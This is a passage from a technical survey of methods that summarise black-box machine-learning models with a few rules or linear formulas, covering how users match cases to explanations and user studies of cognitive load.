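*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) builds a global set of rules from local ones. It starts with one rule for each explained case and repeatedly merges the two rule sets that cover the most similar cases. If two rules have the same outcome, it joins them into a broader one. For example, "deny the loan if the applicant is at least 50 and an office clerk" and "deny if the applicant is at least 40" become "deny if the applicant is at least 40".

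If two overlapping rules have different outcomes, the method keeps the more faithful one unchanged and cuts back the other. Suppose the more faithful rule denies applicants aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, and the other accepts applicants aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. The method cuts the range of each feature separately, so the second rule shrinks to applicants aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000. This removes the contradiction, but the second rule also loses applicants who were outside the overlap. For example, neither rule now covers a 30-year-old who asks for 9,000, whom the second rule previously accepted.

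GLocalX keeps a merge only if the merge does not worsen a score that combines fidelity with average rule length. When no merge helps, it discards the less faithful rules, and the analyst chooses how many to keep. The table gives the fidelity of several summaries, with the number of rules in brackets. The small trees have at most four levels of questions.

| Data and black box | GLocalX | Full decision tree | Small decision tree | All local rules |
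|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.917 (1,068) | 0.908 (28) | 0.880 (6,838) |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.789 (1,014) | 0.780 (30) | 0.627 (1,515) |
| Reoffending, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.906 (452) | 0.886 (30) | 0.658 (1,515) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.853 (976) | 0.836 (28) | 0.794 (2,013) |

A handful of rules can therefore come close to a tree with hundreds. Keeping every local rule was much worse, and fidelity often rose as the analyst discarded rules. For the random forest on reoffending, fidelity rose from 0.829 with 27 rules to 0.874 with six. Setzu and colleagues attribute this to poor rules that had looked good on the small batches of data used for merging.

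A GLocalX summary is more ambiguous than a decision tree, because each case follows exactly one path through a tree but can satisfy several GLocalX rules or none. Setzu and colleagues print a six-rule summary of a model that predicts reoffending, with a fidelity of 0.86. A 30-year-old man with a minor charge, no earlier offences and no time in prison satisfies one rule with the outcome "will not reoffend" and all three rules with the outcome "will reoffend". The method uses the most accurate rule that applies, but the printed summary doesn't give the accuracy of each rule. Two of the rules for reoffending are also redundant for a reader, because anyone who satisfies either of them also satisfies the third. Setzu and colleagues did not test whether people could use these summaries.

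### Boxes that share one explanation

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) proposes explaining classifiers with a combination of rule-like conditions and linear formulas. The method divides the input space into boxes, each defined by a range for every feature. It computes a local linear explanation at each corner of a box. If the explanations differ by more than a tolerance ε, it splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half. It then merges boxes with similar explanations into regions, and gives each region the volume-weighted average of its boxes' explanations.

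The tolerance limits how much explanations may vary within a region, and a larger tolerance produces fewer regions. However, the method checks only the corners of each region. A model whose output falls, rises and falls again may have similar explanations at every corner and a different one in the middle. The number of corners also doubles with each added feature, from eight with three features to 8,192 with 13. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend the maps mainly for models with few features.

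One map uses age, cholesterol and the result of a resting heart trace to describe a model of heart disease. It has four regions made of eight boxes. Cholesterol has 68% of the weight in the first region, and the heart trace has 54% in the second. Unlike a rule, a linear explanation can convey these weights. But the second region consists of three separate boxes that a reader would struggle to remember, and the printed map has no box for a 50-year-old with a cholesterol level of 450.

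With four regions, the maps matched the black box's label on 86% of sampled points for heart disease and 88% for diabetes. Submodular pick with four LIME explanations matched 49% and 56%, and the best competing method on either dataset reached 62%. The comparison held the number of explanations constant but not the amount to read. By Chowdhury and colleagues' measure, a map contained about 59 numbers and the other summaries 12, so about 20 LIME explanations would have taken as much reading as one map. The maps were also less faithful when the black box had a more curved decision boundary. At a fixed tolerance, fidelity was at least 97% for logistic regression but 56% and 69% for a support vector machine.

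Ten students compared the maps with MUSE. They predicted the black box's label 8.5% more accurately with MUSE, but named the most important features in part of the input space 46% more accurately with the maps. The correct answers to the second task came from LIME, which favours a linear format. Seven students found the maps more informative, but only three found them easier to understand.

### Rules and formulas compared

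Rules are easier to match to a new case because the user only has to check their conditions. This advantage depends on the rules having few conditions and not overlapping. If a rule has nine conditions, or if four rules apply and disagree, finding the right explanation can take as much effort as working out a formula.

Which form is more accurate depends on how the black box behaves. If its output is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, two rules describe it perfectly, while the best single line over the range from 0 to 1 has a root-mean-square error of 0.25. The curve $x^2$ has no sharp thresholds, and rules describe it badly. If each rule gives one value for an interval of width $w = 1/K$, the error is

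$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{w^2}{9} - \frac{w^4}{45}} \approx \frac{1}{3K}$$

Matching the error of two straight lines (0.0186) takes 18 rules with equal intervals, so the user would have to keep 35 numbers in mind instead of five. Near the upper end of the range, crossing from one interval to the next changes the rule's answer by about 0.1, although the black box's output barely changes. GIME's probabilities avoid such jumps, but a user can't check a probability as easily as a condition.

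Rules also don't show how strongly a feature affects the prediction within the region they cover. A user who knows that a credit score of 649 or below leads to a predicted default can't tell whether 640 is much safer than 500. A formula would show this through the weight on the credit score.

Some methods therefore use conditions to define the region and a formula to describe the model within it. *GLEAMS* (2024) repeatedly splits the input space into rectangular cells until a linear model fits the black box well in each one. The cell boundaries show where each formula applies, and the formula's coefficients show the effect of each feature there. The user has more to read for each region because each explanation includes both ranges and weights.

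## Knowing which explanation applies to a new case

As with the three car formulas, a summary can contain an accurate explanation for every case and still give worse predictions than one crude formula if the user often picks the wrong explanation.

### What a wrong match costs

A simpler invented example shows how few wrong matches it can take to make two explanations less accurate than one. The black box computes $|x|$ for an input $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best single line is the constant 0.5, with a mean squared error of 1/12. Two lines, $-x$ for negative inputs and $x$ for positive ones, have no error if the user always picks the right one. A user who picks the wrong one is off by $2|x|$, and the squared error averages 4/3, which is 16 times the error of the constant. If wrong matches fall evenly across the range, the pair does worse than the single line once more than 1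 match in 16 is wrong.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any summary. Let $E_1$ be the error of a single global explanation, $E_r$ the summary's error with right matches, and $E_w$ its error with wrong ones. The summary is better as long as the share of wrong matches stays below

$$q = \frac{E_1 - E_r}{E_w - E_r}$$

An analyst can estimate all three errors on held-out cases, because the analyst can run the black box on them.

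It also matters where the mistakes fall. The two lines meet at 0, so a wrong match near 0 adds little error. A user who mismatched only the inputs closest to 0 could get almost 40% of all cases wrong before the pair did worse than the constant. If the black box's output jumped at the boundary, those mistakes would add large errors too.

### Why the lowest error can't decide

ExplainReduce assigns each training case the explanation with the lowest error. In the $|x|$ example, this rule would never pick the wrong line, but applying it to a new case requires the output the user is trying to predict. Gao and colleagues also object that repeating the assignment for every new case would burden both the computer and the user.

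Scoring a summary this way can also make a useless one look good. Suppose ten "explanations" ignore the input and each always predicts the same value, the first 0.05, the second 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. One of them is always within 0.05 of $|x|$, and the same would be true for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, but the user can't tell from them which one to apply.

Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest that the rule can help spot outliers once the output is known. A new case may be an outlier if it fits a different explanation from similar cases, or fits none of the explanations.

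### Matching by nearness

For unseen cases, ExplainReduce finds the nearest training case by Euclidean (straight-line) distance and uses the explanation assigned to it. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that this has "obvious limitations" but found that it worked reasonably well, and they advise analysts to use whatever distance suits their data. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues matched cases the same way when they tested MAME, and for submodular pick they used the nearest of the selected cases. They argue that this makes sense because LIME fits each explanation to work well near its own training case. The argument is weaker higher up MAME's tree, where an explanation describes a whole group, and for submodular pick when K is small, because even the nearest selected case may be far away.

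In the $|x|$ example, nearest-case matching goes wrong only around 0. If the training inputs on either side of 0 are −0.1 and 0.3, inputs between 0 and 0.1 get the wrong line, but the resulting error is small. If we add a second feature that the model ignores but whose values are spread a thousand times more widely, it almost entirely determines which training case is nearest, so about half the matches are wrong. The mean squared error rises to about 2/3, eight times that of the constant. Putting both features on the same scale would help, but a large number of irrelevant features could still cause the same problem.

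Comparing a case with the centre of each group is quicker, but it puts the boundary halfway between the centres, which may be the wrong place. For a model that computes $|x-0.3|$ on inputs from 0 to 1, the right groups are 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. Their centres are 0.15 and 0.65, so the boundary falls at 0.4, and the cases between 0.3 and 0.4, a tenth of the total, get the wrong explanation.

MAPLE, the local method that Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, introduced, uses a measure of nearness that depends on the model's behaviour. It trains a random forest of $T$ decision trees on the black box's outputs. The weight of a training case $z$ in the explanation of case $x$ is

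$$w(z,x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb{1}[z \text{ and } x \text{ reach the same end point of tree } t]}{n_t(x)}$$

where $n_t(x)$ is the number of training cases at that end point. Trees split mainly on features that affect the output, so irrelevant features have less influence than they do on straight-line distance. Together, the weights describe which cases count as close to $x$. A new case gets the selected explanation under whose weights it is most likely. Plumb and colleagues proposed this rule for choosing among a few explanations but did not test it in their experiments.

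Gao and colleagues tried three rules for choosing an explanation with methods that had no rule of their own. One used distance, and the other two used the overlap between an explanation's features and the new case. Distance worked best for every such method except LIME, which did best with the rule that counted how many of the explanation's features were non-zero in the case. That count is informative for text, where most words are absent from any one article. In the car data, few attributes are likely to be exactly zero, so every five-feature explanation would get nearly the same count, which may explain part of LIME's high error there.

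A computer can apply any of these rules, but a person with a printed summary can't search hundreds of training cases. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that people may misjudge distances and apply a local formula where it doesn't hold, even if the formula is accurate in its own neighbourhood. They call this problem "unclear coverage", and it was one of their reasons for developing Anchors.

### Boundaries a user can check

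A rule's conditions define where it applies, and an analyst can give a linear formula a similar boundary. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, put a box around the explained case, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They require the surrogate's output to be within a chosen tolerance of the black box's across at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence.

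To test a box, the method draws random points inside it and rejects the box if any point fails to meet the tolerance. If less than 99% of the box met the tolerance, 459 random points would all pass less than 1% of the time. Because the method tests many boxes, it makes each test stricter and uses more points.

Finding the largest box is much harder than testing one. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of evaluations grows at least in proportion to the number of ways to choose half the features, which is 252 for ten features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm therefore finds a large box that may not be the largest. It finds limits for one feature at a time, then gradually combines features, searching only within the limits it has already found.

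They tested it on synthetic data with five clusters, measuring how much of each case's cluster fell inside that case's region. The table gives averages over 20 explained cases, with linear surrogates.

| Region | Two features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 8% | 0.5% |
| Box grown outwards step by step | 67% | 14% |
| Box from their algorithm | 82% | 53% |

With ten features, the user has to check 20 limits, and nearly half the cluster is still outside the box. The guarantee also covers a share of the volume, not of real cases, which could be concentrated in the 1% where the surrogate may fail.

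*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) uses a cube instead, so the user needs only one number, $w$. The explanation applies to a new case if every feature is within $w$ of its value in the explained case. In the paper's synthetic test, the black box had a slope of 1 in each feature, the explanation had a slope of 0.75, and the largest error allowed was 0.25. Errors can add up across features, so the largest valid $w$ is 1 with one feature, 0.1 with ten and 0.0001 with 10,000. The cube leaves out many cases that also meet the tolerance because errors in different features cancel out.

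An explanation with a boundary can also be reused for other cases inside it. On a credit dataset with 23 features, Dhurandhar and colleagues needed about a tenth as many explanations as there were cases, and made less than 20% as many calls to the black box as LIME. Reuse saves computing time, but a tenth of a large dataset is still far more explanations than a person can read.

### How GIME learns its regions

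GIME learns its regions together with its formulas, so it can move a boundary to reduce the error. Each explanation $k$ has a probability distribution $p(x \mid \psi_k)$ describing the cases it applies to, where $\psi_k$ stands for the region's parameters. The user needs the reverse, the probability that explanation $k$ applies given the case $x$. Bayes' rule provides it:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \psi_k)\,p(k)}{\sum_{j} p(x \mid \psi_j)\,p(j)}$$

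The prior $p(k)$ is the probability of explanation $k$ before anyone looks at the case. Gao and colleagues give every explanation the same prior, so the priors cancel. An analyst who preferred large regions could use unequal priors.

For $p(x \mid \psi_k)$ they use the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which describes directions. Each case is an arrow from the origin, with one coordinate per feature. Scaling every arrow to length one puts all the tips on the surface of a sphere. The distribution is densest at a central direction $\phi_k$ and thins out as the angle from it grows, much like a bell curve wrapped around a sphere:

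$$p(x \mid \psi_k) = C(\tau)\,\exp\!\left(\tau\,\phi_k^{\top}\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right)$$

The product of $\phi_k$ and the scaled case is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. A larger $\tau$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around $\phi_k$, and $C(\tau)$ makes the total probability equal one. All the groups share the same $\tau$, so $C(\tau)$ also cancels when this density goes into Bayes' rule:

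$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\tau \cos\alpha_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\tau \cos\alpha_j)}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the angle between the case and $\phi_k$. Suppose there are two explanations and the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6. The first explanation gets a probability of 73% if $\tau$ is 5 and 98% if $\tau$ is 20.

A user can read the largest entries of $\phi_k$ instead of doing this calculation by hand. A large positive entry for a word means that reviews in the group tend to contain it, and a zero means that the word does not affect how well a review fits the group.

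Gao and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this distribution to a Gaussian (the ordinary bell curve in several dimensions). First, if a Gaussian region involves only some of the features, its covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, no longer has full rank and the density does not exist. Second, the matrix needs an entry for every pair of features to capture the relations between them. The film reviews have 43,548 features, so each group would need about 1.9 billion entries, compared with 43,548 for $\phi_k$. A matrix with entries only for single features would be much smaller but would ignore the relations.

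These objections are weaker against a simpler Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. It needs only one mean per feature in each group, and any feature with the same mean in all groups doesn't affect the comparison. Gao and colleagues report no test of GIME with Gaussian regions, so their results don't show how much the choice matters.

Another drawback of the von Mises-Fisher distribution is that it ignores the length of a case's feature vector, so it gives the cases (1, 1) and (10, 10) identical probabilities. With one feature, only the sign of $x$ remains. The user can choose the right explanation from the sign for $|x|$, but not for $|x-0.3|$ on inputs from 0 to 1, which are all positive. Subtracting the average would put the boundary at 0.5 instead of 0.3. The boundary between any two groups is always a flat surface through the origin unless the analyst adds a feature that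 always equals 1. With that feature, the boundary could fall anywhere.

### Fidelity at different levels of coverage

If GIME's probabilities are informative, its explanations should be most faithful on the cases where those probabilities are highest. Gao and colleagues tested this on the newsgroup articles. They counted an unseen article as covered if at least one explanation's probability reached a threshold, and varied the threshold to cover 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the articles.

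GIME had higher fidelity than the other methods at every level of coverage, and its fidelity rose steadily as coverage fell. Some other methods did not show this steady rise. MAPLE's fidelity, for example, did not always improve when only its most confident matches remained, so Plumb and colleagues' rule for deciding whether an explanation applies was not always reliable on this dataset.

The test covers one dataset, and 20% of its 358 test articles is only about 72. It also can't distinguish good matching from easy cases, since almost any explanation might do well on the articles with the highest probabilities. Testing a single global formula on the same articles would show whether they are easy cases.

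### Whether people find the right explanation

In the user study, the five participants saw information about when each explanation applied. This was $\phi_k$ for GIME, the centre of each group for cluster-then-explain and MAME, and, for MAPLE, the case that the explanation came from. They did not know which method they were using, and the explanations came in random order. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25.

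| Method | Reviews: correct match | Reviews: correct prediction | Cars: correct match | Cars: correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIME | 23 | 21 | 24 | 23 |
| MAPLE | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Explain-then-cluster | 19 | 17 | – | – |
| MAME | – | – | 20 | 19 |
| Cluster-then-explain | 17 | 16 | 21 | 19 |

GIME came first in every column, but by small margins. On review predictions, it led the best alternative by 21 to 19. If two methods were equally good and the answers were independent, one would lead the other by at least that much about 36% of the time. For the other three columns, the corresponding chance is between 12% and 21%. Five answers from the same person are not really independent, so these figures make the evidence look stronger than it is.

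The study shows that people can match cases to explanations much better than chance. The review summaries contained 20 explanations, so random guessing would get about one of 25 matches right, while even the worst method scored 17. The car summaries contained four explanations, so chance would give about six correct matches. The study is too small to show that GIME is easier to use than the alternatives. It also can't show whether any advantage comes from the formulas or from the description of the regions, because both differed between methods. A clearer test would give everyone the same formulas and vary only the description.

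Matching accuracy is also limited because the "correct" explanation is presumably the one the method assigns, which may not be the one that fits the case best. A method with simple but badly placed regions could score highly on matching and still lead users to poor predictions. The score is hard to interpret, too, without knowing how much mismatches increase the prediction error. In the $|x|$ example, matching 92% of cases correctly would give a mean squared error of 0.107, worse than the constant's 0.083, while matching 96% would give 0.053.

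### When no explanation applies

A summary could give no answer when a new case falls outside all its regions. An anchor, for example, makes a prediction only when its conditions hold. Plumb and colleagues recommend using none of the selected explanations if a case is unlikely under all of them. Their weights can also show that several explanations suit a case equally well.

An analyst can't use GIME's probabilities to tell whether a new case resembles any group, because they always add up to one. Suppose a case points away from both groups, with cosines of −0.5 and −0.9. If $\tau$ is 20, the first explanation gets a probability above 99.9%, although the case resembles neither group. A threshold on these probabilities removes cases that lie between groups but can miss cases unlike any of them. An analyst could find those by checking the density $p(x \mid \psi_k)$ before Bayes' rule rescales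 it.

Declining some cases lowers coverage but usually raises fidelity on the rest, for the same reason that Poyiadzi and colleagues give for a surrogate being more accurate over a smaller region. Ribeiro and colleagues measure "human precision", the share of correct answers among the cases where a user feels confident. They consider it essential because someone who is confidently wrong about a model can hardly claim to understand it. As with their anchors, high precision can come with low coverage, so both figures matter.

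A global explanation can serve as a fallback for cases that no other explanation covers. Suppose a summary of $|x|$ contains only the line $x$ for positive inputs. It is exact on half the cases and gives no answer on the rest. If the user applies the constant 0.5 to negative inputs, coverage returns to 100% and the mean squared error is 1/24, half that of the constant alone. The user should know which predictions come from the fallback, because all the error is in those predictions.

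When to use the fallback depends on how far apart the candidate explanations' predictions are, as well as on the probability of a match. If a user has both lines and a 90% chance of picking the right one, the expected squared error is 0.016 at $x = 0.2$ and 0.4 at $x = 1$. The constant's error is 0.09 and 0.25 at the same points, so the pair is the better choice at 0.2 and the constant at 1. The user can check the distance between the predictions without the black box's output. If the predictions nearly agree, it hardly matters which explanation the user picks, but if they are far apart and the match is uncertain, the user should fall back on the global explanation or decline to predict.

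## How much people can take in and remember

Methods for building summaries limit K, the number of explanations, and m, the number of features in each. An algorithm can easily count both, but neither directly measures the reader's effort. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) found that some researchers approximated an explanation's complexity by the size of the model, counting the levels of a tree, the rules in a set or the conditions in a rule. None of the work it reviewed had tested how long people take to understand an explanation.

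### What K and m leave out

Two summaries of the car model could each have four explanations of five features and still differ greatly in the effort they take. Three things besides K and m affect it:

- New concepts: a user can check "more than 92 horsepower" at a glance, but has to learn what counts as "American cars with many cylinders" before using the formula for that group.
- Arithmetic: a user can add up whole numbers in their head more easily than they can multiply a car's weight by 0.0067.
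- Inconsistency: if the weight for cylinders is the same in all four formulas, the user has one number to learn. If it differs, the user has four, and has to remember which belongs to which group.

The capacity of human memory doesn't settle how large K and m can be. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 claim that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. But an item can be a chunk, a group of things that a person remembers as one. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as three American agencies, the CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, the 20 weights in the car summary could be 20 items for one user and far fewer for another who notices a pattern.

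Researchers measure load through its effects, such as how long people take, how many answers they get right, how much they recall and how hard they find the task. Each measure can mislead. People with unlimited time may answer correctly despite a heavy load, and recall matters little to someone who can keep the summary in view. Ratings can reflect things other than difficulty, such as pay. Lage and colleagues point out that online workers may prefer explanations they can finish quickly because they then earn more per hour. Studies often combine several measures, as *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) did with 271 prospective physicians.

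### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of rules by hand and changed one property at a time. To prevent participants from relying on prior knowledge, they invented a system that recommends meals to aliens and another that prescribes them medicine. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables to an alien who is grumpy when it rains. Participants could see the rules while doing three tasks: predicting a recommendation, checking one, and working out whether it would still be right if an input changed.

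The experiments varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each rule's outcome (2 or 5), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how many times each input condition appeared (2 to 5). A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. In some participants' questions it was named and defined on a separate line, while in others it was spelled out wherever it occurred.

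The same group had reported an earlier version of these experiments, using only the checking task, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The table gives the estimated number of extra seconds people took to answer correctly with each change.

| Change to the rules | Lage: meals | Lage: medicine | Narayanan: meals | Narayanan: medicine |
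|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Naming concepts instead of spelling them out | 7.9 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 11.8 |

In the later study, each new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine. The effect of concepts was statistically significant in both domains, meals and medicine. The effect of length was significant in only one of them, and the effect of repetition in neither. An extra line added about three times as much time in the earlier study, so the figures depend heavily on the task and the design.

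Both groups of participants were slower when the rules used a name for a concept than when they wrote it out in full. The researchers had expected the opposite, since names make the other rules shorter. Part of the delay comes from the lines that define the names, but in the later study these added only three lines on average, which would account for three or four seconds of the 8 to 13 second delay. Participants probably spent the rest looking up definitions and applying them to the rules.

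Each group of cases in a summary is a kind of new concept. A user who adds a fifth formula for the cars has to learn another group as well as another five weights, so raising K may add more load than the extra text suggests. However, Lage and colleagues' participants needed every concept to reach the answer, whereas the user of a summary needs only the group that a case belongs to. Once the user knows the groups, an extra one could therefore add less than six seconds per case.

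None of these changes significantly affected accuracy in the later study. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritise accuracy over speed, which they think made any difficulty show up as longer response times. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 participants, while Narayanan and colleagues kept 452 of 600. The figures therefore describe people who could already use such rules, and a less selected group might have made more mistakes as the rules became more complex.

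### More features, and mistakes that people miss

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models of house prices that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its inputs and prediction. The models were otherwise identical, so any difference in performance came from the number of features or from seeing the weights.

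Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants were best at predicting a model's output when they could see its weights and it had only two features. This supports limiting m if the aim is simulatability. But seeing the weights did not make participants more likely to follow the model when that would have helped them, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded participants.

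Low fidelity can't explain this result, because the displayed formula was the model itself. A summary with perfect fidelity and few features could still distract users from an obviously wrong prediction. To spot the mistake, they must compare the prediction with what they know about the house, which is a different task from working out how the model reached it.

An explanation can also be too short. In *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, Luss and Dhurandhar (2021) looked at a neural network that assigned an article from a medical newsgroup to a newsgroup about Christianity. One existing method deletes words as long as the label stays the same. It left six: "effect", "later", "needless", "say", "woman" and "young". These are enough to produce the label but give a reader little idea why the network chose it. Luss and Dhurandhar's method gives a sequence of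 explanations, each using only words from the one before. The shortest kept nine words, including "pregnant" and stems of "medical" and "anesthetic", which led them to suggest that the network had linked the article to abortion.

In this example, nine words were easier to make sense of than six, even though a limit on m would favour the six. Luss and Dhurandhar acknowledge that it isn't obvious in advance whether extra information will help users or overwhelm them. The example concerns a single case, where a few more words take little effort to read. In a summary, the user has to read extra words in each of the K explanations.

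### How people avoid the arithmetic

The effort of using a linear formula also depends on how carefully people calculate. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while they used a global explanation, either a set of weights or a decision tree, to predict a small neural network's output. The network used six attributes to classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility.

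Some students multiplied each value by its weight and added up the results, but rounded heavily and ignored the smaller terms. This was difficult when the total was close to zero, because a small error could change the answer. Others skipped the multiplication. They remembered whether each attribute raised or lowered the prediction, checked whether the wine or mushroom had a high or low value for it, and judged the overall direction. Students using a tree followed the questions from the top. When they could no longer see the tree, some forgot which attribute came next or compared a value with the wrong threshold.

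A larger study with 340 participants and 27,600 trials compared weights, trees and a combination of the two. Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with the mushrooms. Having to recall a tree instead of reading it made participants significantly less accurate at predicting the network's output, but having to recall weights did not. So a rule's conditions may be easy to check on paper, as in the comparison of rules and formulas above, but hard to use from memory.

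Rawshan and colleagues explain this with a computer model of a user's memory. It stores each weight as a single chunk. A tree needs separate chunks for the attribute and the threshold in each question, for each branch, and for the label at each end point. Six weights therefore take six chunks, while a tree with five questions and six end points takes 26. Following three questions to a label takes ten successful recalls. If each recall succeeded 95% of the time, all ten would succeed only 60% of the time. A user who forgets one of six weights can still add up the other five and will often get the right label.

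The model also assigns two seconds to each mental calculation. At that rate, a formula with five features takes about 20 seconds, for five multiplications and five additions (including the constant). But m is a poor measure of the arithmetic in a text explanation. Missing words contribute nothing, so a film review that contains ten of an explanation's 50 words needs only nine or ten additions, and most of the effort goes into finding the words.

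Rawshan and colleagues found that when attribute values were large, participants who approximated the calculation made worse predictions than those who judged by direction and rough size. Users may therefore benefit little from precise weights in a summary meant only for predicting a label. Direction alone isn't enough to predict a numerical output such as miles per gallon.

### Counting shapes instead of weights

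*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) includes a measure of cognitive load in the method that generates the explanation. The method starts from a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Each curve is drawn as a line graph showing how the prediction changes with that feature. A GAM is usually more accurate than a linear formula, but a page full of curves is hard to take in.

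Their unit of load is the visual chunk, a stretch of a curve between two turning points. They base this on research showing that people take longer to understand a graph if its trend reverses more often. A curve with three turning points has four chunks, and a curve with none has one, even if it bends slightly. The total load is

$$\text{load} \;\propto\; \sum_{i \in \text{curves}} (t_i + 1) \;+\; \alpha\, n_{\text{line}} \;+\; \beta\, n_{\text{bar}}$$

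where $t_i$ is the number of turning points in curve $i$. The other two terms count features with a linear effect, which the display can show either as a straight line on its own graph or as a mark in a shared bar chart. Abdul and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the time that people took to read and memorise each kind of display.

The method then simplifies the GAM by smoothing curves to remove turning points, replacing some curves with straight lines and moving these to the bar chart, and dropping some features entirely. A greedy algorithm decides which features to straighten or drop, giving the analyst a range of displays with different cognitive loads and accuracies to choose from.

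In a study with 398 people, Abdul and colleagues compared selected displays with a full GAM and a short linear model. They conclude that their method can reduce cognitive load without losing accuracy, or increase accuracy without adding load. According to NUS Computing's own account, *Human-centred explainable AI*, the study measured people's cognitive load, how well they remembered the explanations, and whether they could apply them to new cases. These measures cover more of what the user of a summary needs than reading time alone.

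Counting visual chunks can give a very different estimate of cognitive load from counting numbers. The curve $x^2$ between 0 and 1 has no turning point, so it counts as one chunk, whereas a summary with four straight lines requires 11 numbers. For a reader who needs only a rough value, one picture of the curve could replace all four lines. Counting chunks is still crude, because a gentle turn counts the same as a sharp one and features left out of the display are assumed to add no load.

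Curves also can't replace groups if the features interact. A GAM of the car model has only one curve for cylinders, which averages over the groups as a global formula does. An analyst could draw separate curves for each group, but would then have to count the chunks in all of them.

### A base formula with a few adjustments

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) address the inconsistency between explanations. They object that methods such as MAME and MUSE are designed to explain each group faithfully, but not to help users remember the explanations or relate them to each other. MAME, for example, lets users move between levels of its tree but doesn't keep the weights stable from one level to the next.

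Incremental XAI gives the user one base formula for typical cases and a few adjustments for the rest. In the paper's main example, the black box predicts house prices in King County, Washington. For houses with less than 2,500 square feet of living area, each additional thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price. For larger houses, the display shows the same $95,000 plus an adjustment of $120,000. If a feature has no adjustment, the user can apply its base weight to every house.

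With two groups, the explanation is

$$g(x) = \sum_{r=0}^{m} \bigl(w_r + \mathbb{1}[x \in S]\,\Delta w_r\bigr)\, x_r$$

where $S$ is the group of less typical cases, $w_r$ is the base weight of feature $r$, and $\Delta w_r$ is its adjustment. Setting $x_0 = 1$ makes $w_0$ the constant in the formula. The method chooses the weights by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(g(x_i) - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{r} |\Delta w_r|$$

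The first term is the squared error against the black box. The second penalises the absolute values of the adjustments, which pushes some of them to exactly zero, as in Lasso.

An invented example with two separate features shows how the penalty decides what to keep. The best weights for the first feature are 16 in the typical group and 18 in the other. For the second, they are 95 and 215. Suppose errors in the typical group count three times as much because it has more cases, and $\lambda$ is 3. For the first feature, the loss is

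$$3(w-16)^2 + (w+\Delta w-18)^2 + 3|\Delta w|$$

For the first feature, the minimum is at $w = 16.5$ with no adjustment, so the user has one number to learn instead of two. For the second, the minimum is at $w = 95.5$ with an adjustment of 118. The penalty removes the small difference and hardly changes the large one. It also moves the first feature's base weight from 16 to 16.5, which makes it slightly wrong for typical cases too.

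The method finds the boundary between the groups by trying different features and cut-off values. It fits linear formulas on both sides of each candidate split and keeps the split with the lowest combined error. The larger group becomes the typical one. The boundary is a single condition on one feature, such as living area, so the user can immediately see which group a new case belongs to.

Bo and colleagues compared the method with a global formula, with separate formulas for the same two groups, and with LIME's local explanations. The black box was a random forest, and each formula used four features. The table gives the average absolute error against the black box's output, so lower values mean higher fidelity.

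| Black box's output | Global | Separate formulas | Incremental | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price | $68.4k | $48.5k | $53.8k | $32.4k |
| Risk of heart disease (percentage points) | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| Miles per gallon | 1.91 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.53 |

The incremental formula kept 73% of the improvement that separate formulas made over the global one for house prices, and more than 90% for the other two datasets. The local explanations had by far the lowest error, but Bo and colleagues fitted a new one around each case. That error measures how well LIME explains a prediction after the model has made it, not how well a user could apply a few remembered explanations to new cases.

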